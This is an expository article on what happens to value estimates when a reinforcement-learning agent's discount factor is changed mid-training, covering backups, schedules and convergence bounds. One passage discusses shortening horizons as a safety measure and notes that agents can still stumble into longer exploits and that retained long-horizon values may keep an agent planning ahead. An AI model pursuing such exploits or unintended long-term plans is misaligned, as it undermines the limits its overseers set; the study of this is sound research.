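# Changing the discount factor during training: what happens to values learned at the old horizon

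## Discount factors, value functions and learning from one's own estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as the position in a game or the joint angles of a robot), picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give rewards that arrive later.

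The discount factor, written γ, settles that. It is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The return from a given moment is the weighted sum of everything that follows:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Designers usually fix γ before training, but they sometimes change it later, by following a schedule, by using a rule that tunes γ during training, or by training a finished agent further with a shorter horizon. By then the agent has estimates of how good each state is that it learned under the old γ, and it is not obvious what happens to them after the change.

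### How far ahead a discount looks

The discount factor γ serves two purposes, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field. It keeps the return finite when the task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. It also encourages the agent to finish tasks sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward.

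One can also read γ as a survival probability. If the interaction has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, it lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average, a length called the effective horizon. Another measure of the horizon is the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, which equals ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
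|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

When the discount factor is close to 1, small changes to it change the effective horizon a lot. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, makes the horizon ten times longer. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and a reward exactly at it keeps about 37% of its weight.

Horizons given in seconds must be compared with care, because some are half-lives and others are effective horizons. OpenAI (2018) reported γ = 0.998 for its agents in the video game Dota 2 as a half-life of 46 seconds of play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper on the same project, multiplied the effective horizon by the length of a step, which gives about 67 seconds for the same γ.

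### Values, and the equation they satisfy

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the discount factor γ as a subscript on both, which is useful because both are defined only for a particular discount factor.

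Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. A state is worth the reward it gives now plus γ times the average worth of wherever the policy leads next. In symbols this is the Bellman equation,

V = r + γPV

where V lists the values of all the states, r lists their expected immediate rewards, and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy.

Suppose that every step gives a reward of 1, forever. Every state then has the same value, so the equation reduces to V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1−γ). This value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore makes a correct estimate of 100 too high by 90, even though the environment and the policy haven't changed.

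Let γ_old be the discount before the change and γ_new the discount after it. The estimates the agent carries over are old-horizon values. The residual is the agent's current estimate minus the correct value under γ_new. In this example, the residual is 90 immediately after the discount changes from 0.99 to 0.9. For a change from 0.9 to 0.99, it would be −90.

How much this matters depends on whether the old values are wrong only in size or also rank the actions wrongly. Murphy works through a three-cell corridor in which the agent earns 1 for stepping out at the far end. At γ = 0.9, moving towards the exit is worth 1 from the nearest cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the farthest. At γ = 0.5, the correct values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The nearest cell's value is unchanged and the farthest cell's old value is 0.56 too high, but moving towards the exit is still the best action in every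 cell, so an agent that kept all its old values would behave perfectly.

Changing the discount factor can change which action is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5, and the agent should go right. At γ = 0.9 the later penalty nearly cancels the reward, so the right branch is worth only 4.5 and the agent should go left. An agent that carried its values over from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9 would choose the wrong branch until it relearned them.

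A longer horizon does not always make the best policy more cautious. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, computed the best routes past a cliff where wind sometimes blows the agent over the edge. With a low γ, the distant goal counts for little compared with the immediate penalty for falling, so the best route is a long detour. With γ = 0.99, the best route is shorter and riskier.

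### Learning values from other values

If an agent knew r and P, it could solve the Bellman equation directly as a set of linear equations. Usually it knows neither, or there are too many states, so it has to correct its value estimates repeatedly.

The basic way to correct a value estimate is the Bellman backup, which replaces a state's value with its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. When γ is below 1, the backup is a contraction, so each round of backups over all states shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated backups therefore converge to the correct values from any starting point, including values learned with a different discount factor.

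A backup corrects one estimate using another, which is why researchers call it bootstrapping. This saves a great deal of data, but it also carries old-horizon values into new estimates. If the discount factor changes to γ_new = 0.9, the first backup for the state that was worth 100 gives 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. This is far above the correct new value of 10 because the 100 on the right-hand side is itself an old-horizon value.

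Temporal-difference (TD) learning does the same with experience in place of a known model. After each observed step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the TD error, and the step size η sets the fraction of it that the agent corrects in each update. With η = 0.1, the first update moves the estimate of 100 in the example to 99.1, whereas a full backup would move it to 91.

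An n-step return depends less on estimated values than a one-step return does. It adds the discounted rewards the agent received over n steps to the estimated value of the state it reached, weighted by γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, that weight is 0.9 for one step and 0.35 for ten. Monte Carlo estimation waits for the end of the episode and uses no estimated values, so old values cannot affect its targets, but those targets are much noisier.

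Q-learning applies the TD idea to Q-values and assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, so its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′. In Murphy's corridor, with all estimates starting at 0 and a step size of 1, the value of the exit spreads back one cell per episode. The nearest cell reaches 1 after the first episode, the middle cell reaches 0.9 after the second, and the farthest reaches 0.81 after the third. Q-learning can use data from any source, including old policies, but it is guaranteed to reach the right values only if every state and action keeps appearing in the data.

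That freedom over data makes a replay buffer possible. The buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and training draws random batches from it. A stored transition contains no discount, so it remains usable when γ changes, and only the value estimates go out of date.

In all but small problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, so an update to one state also changes the estimates for others. It changes the learning target too, since the same network supplies it; Murphy describes such a network as "chasing its own tail". The usual remedy is a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. The training program refreshes this copy periodically or blends it slowly towards the current network. For a while after a change of discount, the targets therefore combine γ_new with values that the copy holds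 from before the change. Murphy also warns that the contraction property may fail when a network approximates the values, so the guarantee above applies only to tables.

Many systems have both a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which is the policy. Training adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. In some designs, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the discount factor affects the actor only through the critic, so whatever the critic retains from γ_old affects the agent's actions.

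### Why anyone would change the discount

The best discount factor depends on the task. Samiei and colleagues tried ten values of γ in small grid worlds and found that effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for gathering scattered items, while 128 steps worked best for a task with a distant, time-limited jackpot.

The usual reason to raise γ during training is to let the agent learn easy short-term skills first. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) compare this with small children, who can wait for a second marshmallow only once they reach a certain age. They argue that a network's early estimates are poor and that a high γ passes the errors in them from state to state with hardly any loss, so it makes sense to keep γ low until the estimates improve. When Zhou and colleagues trained a table-based agent on the cliff task at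 a range of fixed discounts, learning speed barely varied. This is a small piece of evidence, from one task, that the benefit of starting with a low γ depends on using a network, not on short horizons as such.

People lower γ most often for stability. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) points out that deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable at long horizons, so practitioners treat γ as a setting to tune. The paper adds that changing γ implicitly changes the task, and the best policy for the new task may be a poor one for the original.

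Scarce data is another reason to use a lower discount factor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, a shorter horizon than the true one can give a better policy. Amit and colleagues found something similar for value estimates. In randomly generated 4×4 grids with small datasets, estimates learned at a lower γ were closer to the true values at γ = 0.99 than estimates learned at 0.99 itself.

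They explained this by proving that, up to a rescaling of the rewards and the step size, TD learning at a lower discount γ is the same as TD learning at the full discount γₑ with an added penalty of λV², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). When γ is 0.9 and γₑ is 0.99, λ is 0.05. The penalty shrinks large value estimates, which also removes some of the noise. When values are stored in a table, though, the penalty affects only states that appear in the data. Coverage, the set of states and actions in the training data, will matter a good deal for old-horizon values.

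The last reason comes from AI safety, where the aim is to limit how far ahead an agent plans. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues for the extreme version, in which an agent maximizes only its present reward and so has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, including harmful ones. This reduces performance, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version may produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all. *MONA* (2025) treats the choice of horizon as a tradeoff between safety and performance. It adds that a short horizon does not guarantee safety, because an agent can still stumble into a longer exploit if the setup for it happens to be rewarded early.

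For this last purpose, what happens to the old values affects more than efficiency. The estimates of a critic trained at a long horizon include the distant consequences of actions, and bootstrapping feeds those estimates into the new targets, so lowering γ does not by itself make the agent short-sighted.

There are three views of what happens to old-horizon values after the switch. The first is that they help, because an agent that has learned what brings reward soon has a head start on learning what brings reward later. The second is that they fade, because exact backups under γ_new erase them at a known rate, whatever they were. The third is that they persist, because a neural network keeps much of what it learned under γ_old when it receives a limited number of updates on data that covers only some of the states.

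## The case for carrying old values forward: schedules that raise the discount

Discount schedules usually raise γ, on the view that short-horizon values give the agent a head start. Rewards that arrive soon are easier to learn about because fewer random events occur between the action and the reward. Good long-term plans also usually begin with good short-term steps.

Raising the discount factor during training is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. In 1997 Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch, who worked on early neural-network critics, described starting with γ near 0 and raising it after some success. At γ = 0, training the critic is an ordinary prediction problem with no bootstrapping. Each later increase makes the critic account for a little more of the future, when its estimates of the near future are already roughly right.

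Carrying old values forward gives a bigger head start when rewards are close. Suppose γ goes from 0.95 to 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away was worth 0.46 and is now worth 0.86, so the old value already contains more than half of the new one. A reward 100 steps away was worth 0.006 and is now worth 0.37, so the agent still has to learn nearly all of it. If every step gives a reward of 1, the correct value rises from 20 to 100. The residual is then −80, compared with −100 for an agent that starts from zero, so the old values reduce the initial error by only a fifth. They may still save a lot of training time if they rank the actions correctly, because the agent can then act sensibly and collect useful data while it learns the new values.

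### Atari games with a rising discount

The best-known test is by François-Lavet and colleagues. They took the deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that plays Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and kept its other settings as they were. Every 250,000 steps they changed the discount by the rule

γ ← 1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

Each update shrinks the gap between γ and 1 by 2%, which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. A critic that keeps up with the schedule therefore never has a large residual to correct. The discount reached 0.99 at 20 million steps, after 80 updates. This implies that it started near 0.95, so the effective horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

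The comparison agent used γ = 0.99 throughout. Both agents played five games with five random seeds each, and a run's score was the best average it achieved in any evaluation period. These are the averages over the five seeds after 20 million steps:

| Game | Constant γ = 0.99 | Rising γ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | +50% |
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | +64% |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | −2% |
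| Enduro | 846 | 996 | +18% |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | +12% |

The result is clearest in Q-bert, where the worst run with a rising discount scored 12,828 and the best run with a constant discount scored 8,262. In Enduro and Beam Rider, the two sets of runs overlap a little.

The Seaquest average is misleading because three of the five runs with a rising discount scored 2,570, 2,575 and 2,583, lower than every run with a constant discount. The other two scored 11,030 and 11,717. The schedule raised the mean by half but cut the median from 4,280 to 2,583. François-Lavet and colleagues also concluded that the schedule makes training less sensitive to the network's initial weights, which seems inconsistent with these five scores.

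They argue that some runs get stuck because a low discount factor reduces exploration, so the agent can settle into a mediocre strategy and never discover parts of the game. In one Seaquest example, a simple rule that increased the rate of random actions got the agent out of such a strategy. Getting stuck this way is a problem for the head-start view, because the policy an agent learns at a short horizon determines what data it collects afterwards. If that policy is poor in the long run, the agent may not collect the experience that would correct it.

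François-Lavet and colleagues also trained for 50 million steps, holding γ at 0.99 once it got there. In a third version, they lowered the learning rate as well, starting at twice DQN's usual 0.00025 and multiplying by 0.98 at every update. (The paper gives the starting rate as 0.005, which looks like a misprint for 0.0005.)

| Game | Constant γ and learning rate | Rising γ only | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
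|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q-bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

With more training, most of the schedule's advantage disappears. On its own, the schedule helped in three games and did slightly worse in the other three. In Q-bert, the agent with the constant discount took 50 million steps to get about as far as the agent with the schedule got in 20 million, so the schedule mainly saved time. These scores also seem to come from one run per setting, since the first two Enduro figures are identical to the first seed's scores at 20 million steps.

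The combination of a rising discount and a falling learning rate performed best in all six games, by a wide margin in Seaquest. But François-Lavet and colleagues did not test a falling learning rate with a constant discount, so some or even all of the gain could have come from the learning rate.

When γ kept rising past 0.99, scores in Q-bert and Seaquest fell badly, and the agent's average value estimate was severely inflated. Q-learning tends to overestimate because its target takes the maximum over several noisy estimates. An error in one state's value reaches a state 50 steps earlier at 8% of its size when γ is 0.95, at 61% when γ is 0.99 and at 95% when γ is 0.999. When γ rises, the critic keeps its errors along with everything else it has learned, so an error that did little harm at the short horizon can become serious at the long one.

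### Lengthening the horizon of a Dota 2 agent

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is the largest example of a rising discount. In the training run it described in June 2018, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds of play to about five minutes. The ten-month run that produced the winning agent began a few days after that announcement. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the effective horizon in that run grew from 60 seconds to 840. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, report the final discount as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, which is also 840 seconds at 0.133 seconds per step.

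The team changed settings when improvement levelled off, kept the changes that worked and reversed others. They followed no formula and do not claim that the result was optimal. They phased in each increase of the horizon, usually over one to three days.

This system computes its learning signal with generalized advantage estimation, which blends n-step returns of different lengths. At the team's setting, the blend relies on observed rewards for roughly the next 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of play, and on the critic's value estimates for most of what lies beyond. An agent with a horizon of several minutes therefore learns about nearly all of that time through bootstrapping. Just after an increase in γ, the critic's estimates are still the ones it learned at the shorter horizon.

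The agent coped with this. In a separate experiment, the team took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several longer horizons, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes, and at 180 seconds as a control. The longer the horizon, the more often the resulting agent beat the original agent, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. This is good evidence that a skilled agent can take its old-horizon values into a longer horizon and benefit, but the team did not train an agent from scratch at the longer horizons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the old values were better than none. The team expected long-range planning only in agents that were already skilled.

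The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the network and a simpler set of changes. They raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, starting around the twentieth day. They had planned to raise it further, to 840, but Rerun matched the skill of OpenAI Five before that point. Rerun went on to win more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and training it took about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five.

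So the last and largest part of the original increase was unnecessary, as the team acknowledges. Rerun also shows that repeatedly carrying old weights forward can hurt performance. OpenAI Five kept its weights through more than twenty major changes to its network, inputs and game rules, and it levelled off below Rerun, which was trained from scratch. Nobody has isolated how much the horizon changes contributed to this, and their effect may have been small.

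### What sets off the increase

François-Lavet and colleagues raised γ on a fixed schedule, and the OpenAI team raised it when training plateaued. Other researchers have tied the increase to different things, often for reasons that have little to do with reusing old values.

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, also used the clock. They trained a simulated drone to fly over every target cell on a map, with stops to recharge its battery. The drone earned 0.01 for each newly covered cell and lost 0.02 for each step. At γ = 1 the best policy is simply the fastest complete tour, which is what they wanted, but an untrained drone never completes the tour, so its estimated losses keep growing. Their schedule was

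γ = 1 − (1 − γ₀) · 0.1^(s/20,000,000)

where γ₀ = 0.99 and s is the number of steps so far. The gap to 1 shrinks tenfold every 20 million steps, so the effective horizon goes from 100 steps to 1,000 and then 10,000.

One experiment compared schedules that raise the discount during training with constant discounts of 0.99, 0.999 and 1. The agents with the higher constant discounts took much longer to learn to finish the task. The agent at 0.99 learned quickly but ended up with longer routes. The agents with a schedule also learned early, and their final routes were much shorter than those of the agent at 0.99. A faster schedule helped at the beginning but made no difference to the final result.

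All of those drones had a safety filter that blocked any action leaving too little battery to reach a landing zone. Without the full filter, the same schedule made things considerably worse. Theile and colleagues explain that the drone received a penalty of 5 for crashing, and as γ rose, the expected penalty for continuing to fly exceeded it. For a drone that flies on indefinitely and covers nothing new, the discounted return is −2 at γ = 0.99 and −20 at γ = 0.999. It reaches −5 at γ = 0.996, about 8 million steps into the schedule. From then on, a drone that had not yet learned to finish the task did better by crashing. Raising the discount before an agent has learned the task can therefore steer it away from the skill it was supposed to build on.

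In his master's thesis, *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, Chau (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to sort objects by pushing them into one of two goal regions. The arm received rewards only when an object reached the right region or the whole job was complete. The discount rose from 0 to its final value over the first 10,000 of 40,000 training iterations, but it changed only when the target network did, so that the learning targets would not jump between updates. Chau worried that a new network's random value estimates, some of them much too high, would get into the targets, which cannot happen at γ = 0.

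The schedule made no clear difference. The best model kept γ constant at 0.99 and sorted everything in 95% of the test scenes, taking 22.9 pushes on average. The second-best model used the schedule and also completed 95%, but took 25.2 pushes. These two models also used different exploration methods, but the other pairs that Chau compared showed no consistent advantage for either the schedule or a constant γ. Double Q-learning did matter, because the value estimates diverged at γ = 0.99 without it. This technique reduces overestimation by using one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value. Chau trained each configuration only once and did not check whether the schedule alone could have prevented the divergence.

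*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the old idea of waiting for success. A simulated robot arm learned from videos of an expert, with rewards that measured how closely its camera images resembled the expert's. When the task was to put a basketball in a basket, an ordinary agent learned to sweep the ball out of view and move its empty gripper to the basket. This looked enough like the later part of the video to earn a good total reward. The agent sometimes lifted the ball but then dropped it and lost the later rewards, so it came to value lifting less than sweeping.

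Their remedy keeps γ low until the arm can follow the early part of the video. A program tracks k, the number of steps that the arm can follow, and increases it by one when the arm's images match a demonstration in the right order nearly as well as the demonstrations match one another. The discount is then

γ = 0.2^(1/k)

which gives a reward k steps ahead a weight of 0.2. With k = 10, γ is 0.85, and with k = 100 it is 0.984.

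Over eight seeds per task, this method consistently did better than constant discounts of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and generally did better than two clock-based schedules that rose from 0.9 to 0.99. On the basketball task, γ stopped rising for a while as the arm learned to grasp and lift the ball, whereas a clock-based schedule would have kept raising it. This is the best evidence that the timing of the increase matters. However, Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to rewards computed by comparing images, and say it does not arise with ordinary hand-designed rewards, because a designer would give no credit for moving an empty gripper.

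The horizon can also grow with the amount of data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and uses what it learned from earlier ones to better estimate the transition probabilities in each new one. The agent then plans with a discount that may be lower than the one used to measure its performance. Building on the work of Jiang and colleagues, the paper bounds the resulting loss by the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the estimated probabilities, which grows in proportion to γ/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this factor by 45. If performance is measured with a discount of 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same change reduces the first term only from 98 to 90. A low γ is therefore the better choice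 until the agent has good estimates.

Khetarpal and colleagues tested this on random problems with ten states and two actions, where the agent saw five sample transitions per state and action in each task. The best planning discount was below 0.5 after the first few tasks and above 0.7 later in the series of 15. They also adapted a rule from Dong and colleagues (2021), who divided a never-ending learning problem into growing phases and set γ = 1 − 1/T^(1/5) in a phase of length T. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the effective horizon grows very slowly, from 10 steps in a phase of 100,000 steps to 100 in a phase of 10 billion. Planning with the adapted rule produced smaller losses than always planning at 0.99 and, in later tasks, smaller losses than the best single discount chosen in hindsight.

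*AdaGamma* (2026) learns a separate discount for each state instead of using one for the whole problem, with an added training objective that keeps the learned discounts from degenerating. It works with two standard actor-critic algorithms and changes only the bootstrapped part of the critic's target. The discounts change during training, so the critic also has to work with values learned under earlier discounts, but nothing in the method makes the discounts rise over time.

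### Do the old values deserve the credit?

A rising schedule may work because the old values are useful in themselves, or only because a low discount factor keeps training stable while the network is still poor. In the second case, the agent could throw away its values at every increase and lose little beyond the time needed to relearn them.

The POMRL experiments support the second explanation, at least in small problems. The agent carries over its estimates of how the world works but computes a new plan for every task. It keeps no values from one discount to the next, and a rising horizon still helps. The whole benefit comes from matching the horizon to the quality of the estimates.

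Chau's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Raising the discount on a schedule sped up learning in François-Lavet and colleagues' DQN, which lacked double Q-learning and was prone to overestimation, but had no noticeable effect on Chau's robot, which used double Q-learning. If short-horizon values were useful in themselves, one would expect some benefit to remain after overestimation was under control. But the tasks differed, and Chau's schedule started at γ = 0 with rare rewards, so the values learned in its first stage contained little worth keeping.

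Stability cannot be the whole explanation either, because a high discount does not always make training less stable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a search algorithm as it runs, larger constant discounts improved long-range planning but made learning less stable. But *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where an agent moves the atoms of a crystal into a stable arrangement, reports that a higher discount gave steadier convergence and better results when the agent's actions contained a lot of random noise, and that a lower one was preferable only when the noise was low. A schedule that begins with a low γ for stability could be counterproductive on a task like the crystal one with noisy actions.

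The Dota 2 experiment with longer horizons is the best evidence for the head-start view. The agent was already highly skilled when the horizon changed, so early instability cannot explain its improvement. But it kept its policy and its network's internal features as well as its values, and any of these could account for most of the improvement. The policy probably matters a lot. The basketball robot had to be able to grasp the ball before it could learn anything useful from the later rewards, and it would have kept that ability even if its critic had been reset, as long as its actor was not.

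A direct test would make two copies of an agent at the moment γ rises, keep the policy and data the same in both, and replace the critic in only one. None of the schedule studies above did this. Also, not all rising schedules preserve the network. The Atari agent BBF, for instance, raises its discount again after each partial reset.

All of these schedules also raise γ, so they provide little direct evidence about what happens when γ is lowered. After an increase, the old values leave out distant rewards. If the critic is slow to add them, the agent stays short-sighted for longer than intended, which delays training much as a slower version of the same schedule would. After a decrease, a slow critic leaves the agent acting for the long term, which is what lowering γ for safety was meant to prevent. An agent can score well under a rising schedule whether its critic discards old values quickly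 or slowly, so a good score doesn't show how long the unwanted values would last after a decrease.

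## The case that old values fade: exact backups under the new discount

The schedules described so far rely on the agent correcting its old values fast enough. In the simplest setting, one can prove that the agent eventually corrects them, whether γ goes up or down and whatever the old values were, and calculate how long this takes.

The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each state, so correcting one value does not change the others. It also assumes that the backups are exact, meaning that they use the true expected rewards and transition probabilities. Finally, the agent must keep updating every state and complete enough sweeps, each of which updates every state once. The number of sweeps needed depends mostly on γ_new. Neural networks trained on limited data usually violate these assumptions, but the exact case gives a baseline to compare them with.

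### What one sweep does to the residual

Take a fixed policy. Let V_old and V_new be its correct values under the two discounts, and let V_k be the agent's estimates after k sweeps at γ_new, starting from V_0 = V_old. The estimates and the correct values follow almost the same equation:

V_{k+1} = r + γ_new P V_k

V_new = r + γ_new P V_new

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the rewards and leaves

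V_{k+1} − V_new = γ_new P (V_k − V_new)

Each sweep therefore multiplies the residual by γ_new P, and after k sweeps

V_k − V_new = (γ_new P)^k (V_old − V_new)

Each row of P contains probabilities that sum to 1, so multiplying by P replaces each state's residual with an average of the residuals of its possible next states. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the largest residual after k sweeps is at most γ_new^k times the largest initial gap.

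The old discount affects only the size of the initial gap. Once the agent switches to γ_new = 0.9, values learned at 0.95 fade at the same guaranteed rate as values learned at 0.999.

Writing out the sweeps gives another way to see this:

V_k = r + γ_new P r + … + γ_new^(k−1) P^(k−1) r + γ_new^k P^k V_old

After k sweeps of exact backups under the new discount, a state's value is the value of collecting real rewards for k steps and then receiving V_old as a final payment. Each sweep pushes that payment one step further into the future. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) revisits the turnpike theorem, a classical result about such payments. By this theorem, if the discount is below 1 and the horizon is long enough, the best early actions are the same as with an infinite horizon, whatever the final payment is.

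The argument fails at γ_new = 1, because multiplying an error by 1 doesn't shrink it. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) describes the backup here as merely nonexpansive, meaning errors can't grow but don't have to shrink. Old values still disappear if every episode is certain to end, though, because the value after the end is fixed at zero and the correct values spread backwards from there.

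### How large the initial gap can be

The same kind of subtraction gives the gap between the two sets of correct values. Start from V_old = r + γ_old P V_old and V_new = r + γ_new P V_new:

V_old − V_new = γ_old P V_old − γ_new P V_new

Adding and subtracting γ_new P V_old on the right gives

V_old − V_new = (γ_old − γ_new) P V_old + γ_new P (V_old − V_new)

Moving the last term to the left and inverting the matrix gives the gap identity:

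V_old − V_new = (γ_old − γ_new) (I − γ_new P)^(−1) P V_old

where I is the identity matrix. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, derive this as the first step of a longer expansion that builds long-horizon values out of short-horizon ones. The identity has the form of a value function. The gap is what a state would be worth at γ_new if each step paid a reward of (γ_old − γ_new) times the expected old value of the next state.

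To bound the gap, note that (I − γ_new P)^(−1) equals I + γ_new P + γ_new² P² + …, so it can enlarge a vector by at most 1 + γ_new + γ_new² + … = 1/(1 − γ_new). If no reward exceeds R_max in size, no old value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ_old). Therefore

largest gap ≤ |γ_old − γ_new| R_max / ((1 − γ_old)(1 − γ_new))

The right-hand side is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. It is 90 R_max when γ changes between 0.9 and 0.99, in either direction, and 900 R_max when γ changes between 0.99 and 0.999, although that change is only 0.009.

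Feinberg and He (2026) prove more refined results of this kind in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that someone who has solved a problem at one discount factor can estimate its values at another without solving it again.

The gap is this large only when the agent earns the maximum reward at every step. A single reward of 1 contributes far less. If it is 5 steps away, it is worth 0.95 at γ = 0.99 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.36. The gap peaks at about 0.71 for a reward roughly 25 steps away. It is smaller for much nearer rewards, which keep most of their value under both discounts, and for rewards many hundreds of steps away, which keep almost none under either.

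### Why it takes 43 sweeps in one direction and 448 in the other

Return to the agent that earns 1 at every step, forever. Its correct value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. After a switch from 0.99 to 0.9, its estimate after k sweeps is

10 + 90 × 0.9^k

If every step gives a reward of 1, the correct value is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. After a switch from 0.99 to 0.9, the estimate after k sweeps of exact backups is 10 + 90 × 0.9^k, which comes within 1 of the correct value after 43 sweeps. After a switch from 0.9 to 0.99, the estimate is 100 − 90 × 0.99^k, which takes 448 sweeps to come within 1 of the correct value.

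The initial gap is 90 in both cases, but each sweep removes 10% of the remaining gap at a discount of 0.9 and only 1% at 0.99. The number of sweeps needed is roughly the new effective horizon times ln(initial gap / tolerance), where the logarithm is 4.5 in this example. At γ_new = 0, the backup sets each value to the immediate reward and ignores the stored values, so one sweep is enough.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the choice of tolerance, because an error of 1 is 10% of the correct value in the first case and 1% in the second. If the agent only has to get within 10% of the correct value in both cases, the longer horizon takes 219 sweeps, still five times as many as the shorter one.

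It is also useful to compare old values with no values at all. This table gives the number of sweeps needed to come within 1 of the correct value:

| Starting estimate | γ_new = 0.9 | γ_new = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value under the other discount | 43 | 448 |
| Zero | 22 | 459 |

As initial estimates, the old values save 11 of 459 sweeps when γ goes up. When γ goes down, starting from them takes nearly twice as long as starting from zero. This example is unfavorable to the head-start view because the reward never stops and a longer horizon multiplies every value. It also leaves out any benefit the old values may have for choosing actions.

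The number of sweeps depends on the horizon in a similar way in less artificial problems. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, generated random problems with fifty states and rewards between 0 and 1, and counted the sweeps needed to bring the largest error below 0.001, starting from values of zero. The count was 10 at γ = 0.5, 81 at 0.9, 1,075 at 0.99 and 13,097 at 0.999. It rises slightly faster than the effective horizon because the values also get larger.

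These counts assume full backups. With a step size of η, as in TD learning, the constant-reward residual shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − γ_new) per sweep. With η = 0.1, a count of 43 sweeps rises to 448, and a count of 448 rises to about 4,500. Some other update rules are faster than plain backups. Zurek and Chen show that such rules can make useful progress on value errors even when γ is so close to 1 that γ^k hardly falls.

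### When the agent also chooses its actions

So far the policy has been fixed. Q-learning backs up the value of the best next action, and because the maximum is not linear, we can't simply subtract the two equations as before.

The result still holds because taking a maximum over actions never increases the largest error, where error means the estimate minus the true value. At a given next state, let a be the action with the highest current estimate and b the action with the highest true value under γ_new. The estimated maximum is at least as large as the estimate for b, so the error in the maximum is at least the error at b. The true maximum is at least as large as the true value of a, so the error in the maximum is at most the error at a. The error in the maximum therefore lies between the errors the agent already had at b and a.

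*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) turns this into an exact formula. Each sweep still multiplies the residual in the Q-values by an averaging matrix and by γ_new, but the matrix now also averages over next actions, with weights that can change between sweeps. The bound of γ_new^k times the initial gap is unchanged. The bound on the initial gap also carries over, because it holds for every policy, including the best ones.

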